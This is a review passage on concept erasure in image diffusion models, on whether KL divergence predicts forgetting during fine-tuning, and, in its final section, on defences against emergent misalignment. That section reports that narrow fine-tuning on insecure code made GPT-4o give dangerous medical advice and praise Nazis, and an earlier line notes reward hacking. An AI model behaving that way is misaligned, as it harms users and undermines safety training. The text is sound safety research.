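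A general list of concepts to preserve can miss the most important ones. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that erasing nudity with existing methods often stopped the model from drawing people. Its method, ReCARE, builds the list from images of the unwanted concept. It uses CLIP to find the words that best match those images and groups the words by their distance from the concept. It then discards the closest group, which contains words such as "naked", and the most distant one. *GRACE* (2026) does not use a list. It takes the CLIP embedding of each training prompt, subtracts the part that points towards the unwanted concept, and trains the model to generate images that match what is left.

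Adding closely related concepts to the preservation list can weaken the erasure. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erased "cat" while adding tigers, panthers and similar animals to the list one by one. In their example images, this partly protected the other animals, but the cat reappeared more as the list grew.

### The entanglement bound

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no method can avoid this trade-off when concepts overlap inside the model. They look at one cross-attention layer, where the text influences the image, at one denoising step. Each prompt $p$ produces an average activation $\Phi_0(p)$ there. A concept's region is the set of activations from all prompts whose images contain the concept, and $R_c$ is that region extended by a small radius $\rho$ in every direction. The entanglement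 of the unwanted concept $u$ is the share of its region that other concepts also occupy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u \cap \bigcup_{c\neq u} R_c\big)}{\mathrm{vol}(R_u)}.$$

Such volumes can't be computed directly, so $\kappa$ is estimated from 50 prompts per concept as the share of the concept's activations that lie close to an activation from a neighbouring concept. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the estimate is 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

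The bound concerns robust erasure, in which no prompt of any kind produces the unwanted concept with probability above $\varepsilon$. Damage $D$ is the average distance by which erasure moves the activations of prompts for other concepts. The theorem states that

$$D \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L},$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activation moves. The proof has three steps:

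1. Before erasure, a horse prompt produces a horse with probability 1, and afterwards with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Its activation must therefore have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
2. Wang and colleagues assume that every activation in the horse region moves at least this far, including those that come from donkey prompts.
3. They also assume that at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts fall in the overlap. Multiplying this share by the minimum distance gives the bound.

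The measured value of $L$ was about 0.174. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, horse prompts must then move by at least 5.5 units, and prompts for other concepts by at least 4.4 on average. For castle, the minimum average for other concepts is only 1.5.

### What the proof leaves open

The assumption in step 3 is too strong if "other concepts" means everything else the model can draw. Suppose there are 100 other concepts, each with a region the same size as horse's, and only donkey's region overlaps horse's, covering 80% of it. Then $\kappa = 0.8$. If prompts are spread evenly over the 100 regions, 80% of donkey prompts fall in the overlap, but only 0.8% of prompts for all 100 concepts do. The bound is therefore more believable for close neighbours than for average damage across the whole model.

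Step 2 is also questionable. A donkey prompt doesn't produce a horse, so robust erasure does not itself require changing that prompt's activation. The model also receives the word "donkey", and an edit could use that word to treat two prompts differently even if their activations at one layer are almost the same. In the earlier two-weight example, the control loss kept an overlapping input's output unchanged, so overlap alone doesn't make damage inevitable.

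Moving an activation does not necessarily make the picture worse, because the constant $L$ sets only an upper limit on how much the picture can change for a given movement. When two methods, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, erased castle, they moved the neighbours' activations by almost the same distance (72 and 76 units on another scale). Yet the neighbours kept 83% of their original accuracy with AdvUnlearn and only 32% with STEREO. The case that robust erasure must spoil related images therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

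### Where thirteen methods fall

Wang and colleagues erased each of the five concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with thirteen methods and used CLIP to classify the resulting images. Indirect prompts describe a concept's typical surroundings, such as a jockey at a racetrack, without naming it. The table gives averages in percent for some of the methods. The last column shows accuracy on neighbouring concepts relative to the original model.

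| Method | Erased when named | Returns from indirect prompts | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 58.7 | 100 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

On average, none of the thirteen methods erased more than 90% of the target concept while keeping more than 80% of the accuracy on neighbouring concepts. Twelve kept over 85% on unrelated concepts, so the damage was mostly to related ones. This is a good reason to test an erased model on closely related concepts, because testing only on miscellaneous objects could make it look almost undamaged.

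However, methods that erase a concept about equally well can differ in how much they damage neighbouring concepts. SLD erased horses and the other targets about as thoroughly as STEREO on these tests, yet kept three times as much of the neighbours' accuracy. In exchange for the extra damage, STEREO may resist attacks that these prompts do not include, since it trains against artificial word embeddings chosen to bring the concept back. TRUST, which is designed to limit side effects, erased 94.2% and kept 76.4%, whereas SalUn erased 93.7% and kept only 58.4%. Much of the damage from existing methods is therefore avoidable, whatever the minimum possible damage is.

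The relation with $\kappa$ is also less clear than the headline result suggests. With STEREO, the neighbours' accuracy fell steadily from 32% for castle to 2% for dog. But dog's neighbours were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs, so a model that can no longer draw any dog should fail on them. Horse has the same problem, because mares, stallions, foals and ponies are horses. Mares alone overlap with 78% of the horse activations, and donkeys with 41%. Donkeys are still close enough to be at risk, but the estimate of 0.81 overstates how much of the horse region belongs to other animals.

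Wang and colleagues later tested four methods on snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car. As the estimated $\kappa$ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, the neighbours' average accuracy fell only from 65% to 59%. In their detailed results, however, methods achieved both more than 90% erasure and more than 80% preservation only for castle or snake, the two least entangled concepts. SEOT did best, erasing 98% of castles and keeping 98% of the neighbours' accuracy. These results support using $\kappa$ as a rough warning before erasure, but not as a precise forecast of damage.

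### Whether weaker erasure escapes the bound

The bound on the required movement shrinks in proportion as erasure gets weaker. It halves if some prompt still produces a horse half the time, and falls to zero if any prompt still produces one every time, even if every other prompt is safe.

Developers can therefore avoid the bound if they don't need robust erasure and only want, say, the word "horse" to stop producing horses. SEOT came close to this. It removed horses from 81.5% of the images whose prompts named them and kept 97% of the accuracy on neighbouring concepts. Indirect prompts still produced horses 38.5% of the time, down from 75.5%. That may be acceptable for a company that wants to avoid drawing a trademarked character by accident, but not for one that expects users to try to get around the restriction.

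Real methods are hard to place on the theoretical curve because $\varepsilon$ depends on the worst prompt, while Wang and colleagues estimate it with the average rate on indirect prompts. A method with an average of 3.5% could still have one prompt that produces the erased concept every time, in which case the theorem would not require the method to do any damage.

### CARE: subtracting less of the target

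*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) makes the best case for more careful engineering. Its method, CARE, which is separate from ReCARE, edits the activations while the model generates an image and leaves every weight unchanged, so it has no anchor loss. It still uses retained concepts, which requires the same choice about which ones to protect.

In a cross-attention layer, each token of the prompt has a value vector $v$, which carries information about what to draw. An earlier method, AdaVD, records the target's value vector $t$ and subtracts the part of $v$ that points along it. But Snoopy's vector also contains features that Mickey Mouse shares, such as being a cartoon. CARE therefore replaces $t$ with

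$$d = \Big(\frac{1}{M}B^\top B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t,$$

where the rows of $B$ are the value vectors of $M$ retained concepts (usually six). This shrinks the parts of $t$ that are common among the retained concepts. The edited vector is

$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{d\cdot v}{d\cdot d}\,d,$$

where the gate $\delta$ is large only if $v$ resembles the target.

Suppose the first number in a vector represents "Snoopy" and the second represents "cartoon". The target is $t = (1, 1)$, and the only retained concept, Mickey, is $(0, 1)$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the matrix in brackets has 0.5 and 1.5 on its diagonal, so $d$ points along $(3, 1)$. If the gate is fully open, AdaVD changes Mickey to $(-0.5, 0.5)$, while CARE changes it only to $(-0.3, 0.9)$. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the direction of $d$ approaches $(1, 0)$ and the change to Mickey disappears. As $\gamma$ becomes very large, CARE's result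 approaches AdaVD's.

Upman and colleagues measured preservation with FID and erasure with the CLIP similarity between an image and the target's name. When they erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion v1.4, Mickey's FID was 4.43 with CARE and 5.72 with AdaVD. CARE's FID was also 12% to 18% lower for SpongeBob, Pikachu, dogs and legislators. CARE erased Snoopy slightly better too, with a CLIP score of 19.42, against 20.28 with AdaVD and 28.51 before erasure. The gap between AdaVD and the training-based methods was far larger than the gap between CARE and AdaVD. SPM, the best of the training-based methods in the comparison, had an FID of 33 for Mickey.

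Erasing Snoopy and Mickey together was less successful. The retained concepts again had lower FIDs, but Mickey was erased less completely than with AdaVD, with a CLIP score of 22.55 compared with 19.93.

The detailed results also cast some doubt on how well CARE preserves Mickey when only Snoopy is erased. Mickey's CLIP score fell from 26.50 to 23.92 with CARE but was 26.53 with AdaVD. The fall with CARE was about two-thirds as large as when Mickey was one of the characters being erased. SpongeBob's score also fell, from 27.30 to 22.74, yet it was 27.24 when CARE erased both Snoopy and Mickey. It is hard to see why erasing more characters would do less harm, so some of these scores may be wrong. If they are right, there was a real loss that the lower FID did not reflect.

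The comparison for celebrities is more convincing because Upman and colleagues ran both settings themselves. When they erased Bruce Lee, his CLIP score was 17.19 with CARE and 18.95 with the AdaVD setting, and the FID for Tom Cruise was 6.53 with CARE and 11.72 with the AdaVD setting. But when the retained concepts were people closely related to Bruce Lee, the CLIP score rose to 22.88 and the FID to 9.98. Protecting concepts too similar to the target leaves little to subtract. Amara and colleagues found a similar effect when tigers and panthers made the cat reappear. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.1 almost cancelled the erasure and gave a CLIP score of about 30.

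### Do the two papers conflict?

The two papers conflict much less than their titles suggest. The bound sets a minimum amount of damage for robust erasure, and CARE's results show that AdaVD did more damage than it needed to. The prompts in CARE's main tests also name the target, so the results provide little information about $\varepsilon$. CARE's gate opens only for tokens that resemble the target, so a prompt for a white cartoon beagle on top of a red doghouse might still produce Snoopy.

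The bound also does not rule out substantial gains from better engineering. Wang and colleagues did not test CARE or AdaVD, and their experiments left out characters, styles and celebrities, where CARE did best. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports another promising result, in which a classifier never recognised the erased concept but still recognised related ones 78% of the time.

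CARE's weaker erasure of Mickey and its dependence on $\gamma$ fit the trade-off that Wang and colleagues describe. Running CARE on their indirect prompts, with neighbours that are not just kinds of the target, would show whether it gets closer to the limit or mainly reduces damage by allowing more leakage. For now, the evidence supports choosing retained concepts that share features with the target without being versions of it. Thorough erasure will probably still harm some closely related concepts.

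## Teaching a language model a new skill: does KL divergence predict forgetting?

When researchers began training language models on human preferences around 2019, they added a KL penalty to limit reward hacking, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. Shenfeld and colleagues recount that by 2022 the developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had noticed that the penalty also reduced forgetting.

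Shenfeld and colleagues went further in 2025, claiming that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets on other tasks. Earlier work had linked forgetting to changes in the model's outputs on old tasks. That link is almost true by definition, but it is hard to use because nobody can list everything a language model could do before fine-tuning. Measuring the divergence on the new task requires no old data.

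### Reinforcement learning and supervised training compared

The claim came from a comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked answers that someone else wrote.

Shenfeld and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open language model, three skills separately: solving maths problems, answering chemistry questions and calling software tools. For maths and chemistry, the worked answers came from two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, and had to reach the correct result. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, the method that Flow-GRPO adapts to image generators, with 64 answers per question and no KL term. Each answer received a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not.

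The researchers measured forgetting on six tests unrelated to the new skill, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, following instructions and writing code. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared how much each forgot as it gained the new skill. With reinforcement learning, scores on the six tests hardly changed as the new skill improved. With supervised training, even a small gain in maths came with a sharp drop in those scores. Supervised training on chemistry or tool use caused milder losses at first, but they grew quickly as the model approached its best accuracy.

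The robot policy OpenVLA 7B showed the same pattern. It learned to pick up a can, either from another robot model's successful attempts or by reinforcement learning, and the test for forgetting was how well it could still open and close drawers.

Larger versions of Qwen, with 7 and 14 billion weights, started with better general abilities but still lost a substantial part of them in supervised training on chemistry. The damage also appeared in the model's features, not only in test scores, which can fall simply because a model starts formatting its answers differently. Shenfeld and colleagues compared which Wikipedia paragraphs lay close together in those features before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training that had reached about the same accuracy.

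### A toy task with many right answers

Finding out what predicts forgetting takes far more training runs than is practical with a language model, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small substitute, ParityMNIST. A network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. This imitates language tasks in which many texts can be equally good answers.

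They first trained a three-layer network on both ParityMNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much of FashionMNIST it forgot.

Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original network gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. Several fine-tuned networks could then be perfectly accurate and yet differ greatly in how far they have moved:

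| Fine-tuned output for an even digit | KL divergence, fine-tuned model first |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.71 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 1.02 |
| All five even digits, equally often | 0.11 |

The first two rows correspond to the labels in two of the supervised runs. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct digit, so the network could converge to any mixture of correct digits.

Each method supplied about 500 results, counting checkpoints saved partway through training. When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence on the digits, the results from reinforcement learning and from both sets of supervised labels fell on one curve. A quadratic fit gave an R² of 0.96, which means that the curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. They then tried the same kind of fit with other measures of change:

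| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, frozen model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in features (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Shenfeld and colleagues write that no alternative came close to the first measure, but the second comes very close. The table is good evidence for measuring outputs rather than weights or features, but it only weakly supports choosing one order of the KL divergence over the other.

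The experiments also cast doubt on an explanation based on how many weights change. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning alters only a few of them. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to the usual low-precision number format, which rounds away very small updates. When they used a more precise format, the model performed identically, but the changes were no longer limited to a few weights.

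The fit was weaker for the language models, with an R² of 0.71. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in estimating both the divergence and the accuracy. That is plausible, but other factors could also weaken the fit.

This correlation might arise because some property of reinforcement learning causes both low divergence and low forgetting. To test this, the researchers calculated the labels that reach perfect accuracy with the least possible divergence, by removing the wrong digits from the original network's output and rescaling the rest. The last row of the first table shows these labels for the example above. Supervised training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, supervised training on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. Supervised training therefore does not have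 to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In these experiments, the amount of forgetting depended on which answers it taught.

### Why on-policy training stays close

Training is on-policy when the current model generates the answers it is trained on. The argument that on-policy training keeps a model close to where it started is simplest when the reward is either 0 or 1.

Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers to a question, and $S$ the set of correct answers. Rewarding only correct samples gives the model a target $p_S$, which is $p$ with the wrong answers removed and the others rescaled. For any distribution $q$ that contains only correct answers,

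$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_S) - \log p(S),$$

where $p(S)$ is the chance that the model currently answers correctly. The last term does not depend on $q$, and the first term on the right is zero only when $q = p_S$. Of all the ways to be perfectly accurate, the target is therefore the one closest to the current model.

Training moves the model towards this target, draws new samples and repeats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the process converges to the perfectly accurate model closest to the original, among those the network can represent. Supervised training does not favour models close to the original, because its target comes from outside the model and could be anywhere in $S$.

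The same reasoning suggests that a KL penalty may add little to reinforcement learning. With a reward of 0 or 1, the optimum of the KL-regularised objective multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so it approaches $p_S$ as the anchor weight goes to zero. Ideal training with no penalty therefore leads to the same distribution as training with a very small penalty.

The proof assumes a family of distributions that neural networks do not generally form. It also shows closeness in the KL divergence with the fine-tuned model as the first argument, whereas the best predictor in the toy task had the frozen model first. The proof covers only answers to the new task, so it does not explain why staying close to the frozen model on that task should protect other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain the mechanism.

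Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training in pushing the model away from wrong answers. To find out which difference matters, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved much like GRPO. A method that learned from a fixed set of right and wrong answers behaved much like ordinary supervised training. The reduction in forgetting thus seems to come from on-policy data.

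Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. In one comparison, they taught Llama 3.1 8B to solve Countdown puzzles, in which the solver writes an equation that combines given numbers to reach a target. Supervised training raised accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered the average score on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised accuracy by 60.4 points and the average score on other tasks by 0.5.

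Their explanation also involves KL divergence, but between the model and the ideal final distribution rather than the original model. Supervised training minimises the divergence with the ideal distribution as the first argument, so the model must spread its probability to cover every example. Reinforcement learning minimises it with the model as the first argument, so the model can match one part of the ideal distribution and leave other parts alone.

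Chen and colleagues illustrate this with bell curves. The ideal distribution has one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. If the model has only one peak, it can't learn the new task without losing old knowledge, and reinforcement learning causes slightly more forgetting than supervised training. If the model has two peaks, reinforcement learning moves the spare peak to the new task and leaves the old-knowledge peak almost untouched, while supervised training takes probability away from the old-knowledge peak. Even with two peaks, reinforcement learning starts to cause forgetting when the new task is far from anything the model already does.

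### How well the prediction holds up

Chen and colleagues also tested directly whether KL divergence predicts forgetting. They measured the divergence on the new task, with the frozen model as the first argument, in 18 runs covering two small models, three tasks and three training methods. The correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which gives an R² of about 0.27, far below the 0.71 that Shenfeld and colleagues found.

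Part of the gap comes from combining tasks whose divergences have very different scales. Supervised training produced divergences of 25 to 61 for instruction following and 797 to 1,255 for Countdown. When calculated for each task separately from the published results, the correlation is about 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both general knowledge and Countdown, though each figure is based on only six runs.

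KL divergences are not comparable between tasks. Llama reached a divergence of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown with no loss on other tasks, while Qwen reached only 3.0 after one supervised run on general knowledge and lost 14 points. A developer therefore could not choose a safe limit on one task and apply it to another.

Even within a task, most of the correlation may come from the difference between GRPO, which has low divergence and little forgetting, and the other methods. Chen and colleagues used two kinds of supervised training, one on a larger model's answers and one on the original model's own correct answers. In four of the six comparisons between these two, the run with the larger divergence forgot less.

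The runs on the model's own answers raise a further difficulty. Those answers are samples from $p_S$ for the original model, the same target as the labels that worked well in ParityMNIST. Yet with this training, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points after learning general knowledge and 25.3 after Countdown, whereas it lost almost nothing with GRPO. The divergences were also large, at 39 and 797, so the model did not stay near the distribution its training data came from.

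A likely reason is that the model trained for two epochs on at most five sampled answers per question, so it can learn those particular texts instead of the distribution they were sampled from. The toy network had only ten possible answers, so a few hundred samples could represent the distribution well. With a lower learning rate, the language models forgot less but also learned less.

When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each epoch, supervised training caused little or no forgetting and matched the accuracy it had reached with the larger model's answers. This takes less compute than generating new answers at every step.

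The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original. For a given task, a method that produces a much smaller KL divergence will probably cause less forgetting, but small differences in divergence are weak evidence of which of two models has forgotten more.

### Low divergence and a penalty on divergence

Even if models with low KL divergence on the new task have usually forgotten little, adding a penalty on this divergence may not reduce forgetting. The penalty can lower the divergence in a way that does not protect old abilities.

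Even researchers in the field confuse the two. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) lists KL regularisation as one of two reasons why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, but those runs had no KL term. The tests with special labels in ParityMNIST do not establish the second claim either. They lowered the divergence by changing the labels, so training involved no trade-off between fitting the labels and reducing a penalty.

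Such a compromise is hard to avoid in supervised training. Suppose the frozen model gives the next word in a training answer a probability of 1%. The new loss pushes that probability up, while the penalty pulls it back towards 1%. As in the two-weight example, where the new input was anchored, the penalty reduces the damage only by reducing the new behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the reward and the penalty can favour the same answer, because any correct answer earns the reward, including those the frozen model already favours.

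However, the penalty may be redundant where it agrees with the reward. Chen and colleagues trained with GRPO with a penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ and without one. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar in every case except Llama learning to follow instructions, where the runs without a penalty did not match those with one.

### A penalty that did not help

The clearest negative result for supervised training comes from Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (October 2026). In *Towards Continual Learning*, they trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, on examples of such reasoning. They added a KL penalty with the fine-tuned model as the first argument, computed on the words of the training answers. The table shows their results for FinQA, which asks questions about financial reports. General ability is the average score on five tests,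 which cover science, broad knowledge, arithmetic, coding and following instructions.

| Anchor weight λ | FinQA accuracy | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 78.0 |
| 0 | 73.4 | 23.6 |
| 0.001 | 73.4 | 23.2 |
| 0.01 | 71.3 | 21.3 |
| 0.1 | 66.0 | 10.6 |

The two smaller weights made almost no difference to forgetting, and the largest made it much worse. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the model solved no problems on the coding test. A weak penalty could not explain this, because the penalty had clearly affected FinQA accuracy.

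The result is also hard to explain as a compromise between the old and new behaviour. In the paper's main experiments, the original model scored 70.5 on FinQA. If that figure is comparable, the model trained with $\lambda = 0.1$ was worse than the original at both the new task and the old ones. A large enough penalty should keep the model near the original, which scores 78.0 on general ability, so the decline would have to reverse at some higher weight.

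One possible cause is that the penalty compares predictions only along the training answers. In a test, the model writes its own long chain of reasoning, where each word affects the next, so small changes can accumulate in text that the penalty never covered. Unstable training could also produce such a result. The three weights were tested at one learning rate, and the study's other experiments show that plain training on FinQA is quite sensitive to that rate.

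The results on science questions are less negative than the paper's summary. General ability was 62.5, 60.1 and 64.3 at the three penalty weights, while accuracy on the new task fell from 81.7 to 75.9. Chavan and colleagues ran no control without a penalty here. In their main experiments, plain training on science lowered general ability by 25.5 points, compared with 14 to 18 points in these runs. The test settings differed somewhat, so this comparison is rough, but the penalty may have helped.

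The study's own method, Subspace Tuning, avoids forgetting without a KL term. It finds the directions along which each weight matrix acts most strongly and blocks updates to the top 99% of them. On FinQA, the model scored 73.0, about the same as with ordinary training in the main experiments, and its general ability rose slightly, from 81.0 to 82.3. In several experiments, KL divergence on Wikipedia text was also two to four times lower than with ordinary training. The study therefore supports a link between low divergence and low forgetting, but it found no reliable benefit from penalising divergence.

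### Penalties that did help

Riemer and colleagues obtained a much better result with the same form of penalty. They used LoRA to train Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five short writing tasks, such as simplifying a text, writing a headline and replying sympathetically in a conversation. Each task had only 1,000 training examples. They measured forgetting on the same six tests as Shenfeld and colleagues.

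Plain training did surprising damage given how small the datasets were. The 14-billion-weight model lost 20.9 points and ended slightly below the 1.5-billion-weight model's starting score.

They tried two remedies, separately and together. The first was the KL penalty, with the fine-tuned model as its first argument. The second, which they call approximate replay, adds ordinary web text as a substitute for Qwen's original training data, which its developers have not published. The table averages the results over four model sizes. For the replay column, they used three pieces of web text per task example.

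| Penalty β | Gain on new task, no replay | Forgetting, no replay | Forgetting, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 15.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

With replay and $\beta = 0.001$, forgetting fell from 15.4 to 2.0 points, while the gain on the new task was 2.7, no lower than with plain training. Heavier penalties removed almost all forgetting but reduced learning.

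The measure of learning is somewhat insensitive. It measures how similar a generated answer is to a reference answer, and the models already scored about 81 out of 100 before training, so two models could show the same gain and still differ in quality. Even so, the reduction in forgetting is large and appears at every model size.

Marek and colleagues asked what to do with general text once it is part of training. Their KL penalty puts the frozen model first and applies to the general text, not to the new task. When the frozen model wrote that text, the penalty has a close relationship with ordinary next-word training. For the frozen distribution $p_0$ and the fine-tuned distribution $p_\theta$,

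$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}[\log p_0(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

The first term does not depend on $\theta$, and the second is the next-word loss on text from the frozen model. The two methods therefore have the same gradient on average, but next-word training gives a noisier one. If the frozen model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, next-word training uses one sampled word at a time as the only right answer, while the KL penalty uses all three probabilities at once.

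The KL penalty's advantage over next-word training depends on where the text comes from. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on educational web pages and then on mathematical text. The model forgot least with a KL penalty on web text like the original, either real or generated by the model itself, but next-word training on the same text was only slightly worse. The penalty's advantage was much larger in the earlier Verilog example when the text came from another model's training data, because the two losses then had different targets.

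Riemer and colleagues also tried self-generated text, but found the samples too similar to one another to help much. The samples that Marek and colleagues generated from a bare document marker ranged from medical abstracts to Python code. Different prompting may explain why the results differed, although Riemer and colleagues do not describe their procedure in detail.

Replay also let Marek and colleagues train small models at a high learning rate and finish sooner without much forgetting. Without replay, a low rate reduced forgetting but required proportionally more steps. They tested this mostly on models with a few million weights, so the time saved could be different for larger models.

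### Do the inputs explain the disagreement?

The failed FinQA experiment applied the KL penalty only to inputs from the new task, while Marek and colleagues applied theirs to general text. This difference may mean that a KL penalty prevents forgetting only when its inputs resemble the old tasks. The table lists the evidence.

| Experiment | Text on which the penalty acts | Effect of adding the penalty |
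|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, GRPO | The model's own answers to the new task | Little change in most cases |
| Chavan and colleagues, FinQA | Training answers for the new task | No benefit, and harm at λ = 0.1 |
| Riemer and colleagues, no replay | Training answers for the new task | Forgetting fell from 15.4 to 8.4 at β = 0.001 |
| Riemer and colleagues, with replay | Probably web text as well as training answers | Forgetting fell from 4.6 to 2.0 at β = 0.001 |
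| Marek and colleagues, Verilog | General text | Almost no forgetting |

The third row contradicts the simple form of the hypothesis. Riemer and colleagues, like Chavan and colleagues, computed the penalty on the new task alone, yet it nearly halved forgetting without reducing the gain on the new task. Both studies also put the fine-tuned model first in the KL divergence and used the same three penalty weights, so neither the order of the models nor the nominal strength of the penalty explains why the results differ.

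The inputs still seem to matter. At $\beta = 0.001$, adding web text reduced forgetting from 8.4 to 2.0 points with no loss of learning. Some of that improvement must come from training on the web text, because replay without any penalty reduced forgetting to 4.6 points. At $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty on the new task had already removed most of the forgetting, so adding web text helped little.

A weaker version of the hypothesis fits the results better: a penalty protects an ability more when the penalised text has more in common with it, whether or not that text comes from the new task. The writing tasks used ordinary English on many subjects, so a penalty on them may have kept the model's predictions stable for much other text. Answers about financial reports are narrower, and a penalty on them may do little to protect coding ability. This version would also fit the smaller losses that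 Chavan and colleagues found after training on science, which is closer to several of their general tests.

But we can't attribute the whole difference to the inputs, because the two studies differ in too many other ways. Riemer and colleagues trained small LoRA matrices on short answers, while Chavan and colleagues trained every weight on long chains of reasoning. After plain training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model lost 17 points in the first study and Qwen3-8B lost 54 in the second, on different tests. A light penalty may be enough to prevent moderate drift but not a collapse. As with image generators, the same penalty weight also may not constrain the model equally in both studies.

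A direct test would fine-tune Qwen3-8B on FinQA several times and change only the text on which the penalty acts: the training answers, answers the model writes itself, or general text from the frozen model. Each version would need a range of penalty weights and learning rates to produce whole trade-off curves for comparison. It would also help to measure the final divergence on both FinQA and general text, since Chavan and colleagues report the accuracy of their penalised models but not their divergence. If the penalty reduced divergence on FinQA but general ability remained just as low, divergence on the new task would be a symptom of forgetting in that setting, not a cause. If divergence hardly fell, the experiment would show only that this penalty was ineffective at reducing it.

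## Preventing narrow fine-tuning from making a language model broadly misaligned

Fine-tuning can damage a language model's safety training as well as its skills. In 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o to answer ordinary coding requests with code that contained security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Training on subtly bad advice about medicine, law or finance has the same effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

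*Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, describes broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning as a form of catastrophic forgetting in which the model forgets its earlier alignment. An anchor loss is therefore an obvious remedy, but it may also hinder learning from the fine-tuning data, because both the answers being taught and the damage to be prevented are harmful answers. When a model forgets general knowledge while learning Verilog, by contrast, the new skill is different from the damage.

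The problem matters most to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because data that looks harmless enough to pass inspection can still make a model broadly misaligned.

### Five defences

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares defences that such a company could apply during training. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on four harmful datasets of 5,400 examples each. One dataset contained insecure code, and the others subtly harmful answers about law, medicine and security.

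They then asked each model eight general questions in three formats. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also asked questions from the field of the training data, where harmful answers show only that the model learned what it was taught. (For the same reason, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) leaves such questions out of its measure of emergent misalignment.)

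Kaczér and colleagues wanted to reduce misaligned answers outside the field of the fine-tuning data but keep their rate high within it, because a defence should not stop customers from teaching a model unusual behaviour. A company that regards the harmful data as an accident would be glad to lower both rates.

The first defence is a KL penalty with λ = 0.1. Kaczér and colleagues compute it on the fine-tuning data, so it penalises changes to the model's predictions on the same harmful answers that the main loss trains it to give. The second is the feature-distance penalty of Mukhoti and colleagues, applied to every fifth layer.

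Two other defences make harmful answers more likely during training, so that training shifts the weights less toward producing them. Persona-vector steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. The vector is the average difference between the activations for malicious answers and those for helpful ones. Inoculation prompting instead uses a system prompt that instructs the model to be malicious. Developers remove the vector or the prompt after training.

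The last defence, interleaving, is a form of replay that mixes harmless general conversations into the harmful data. The table gives percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four datasets from the published results.

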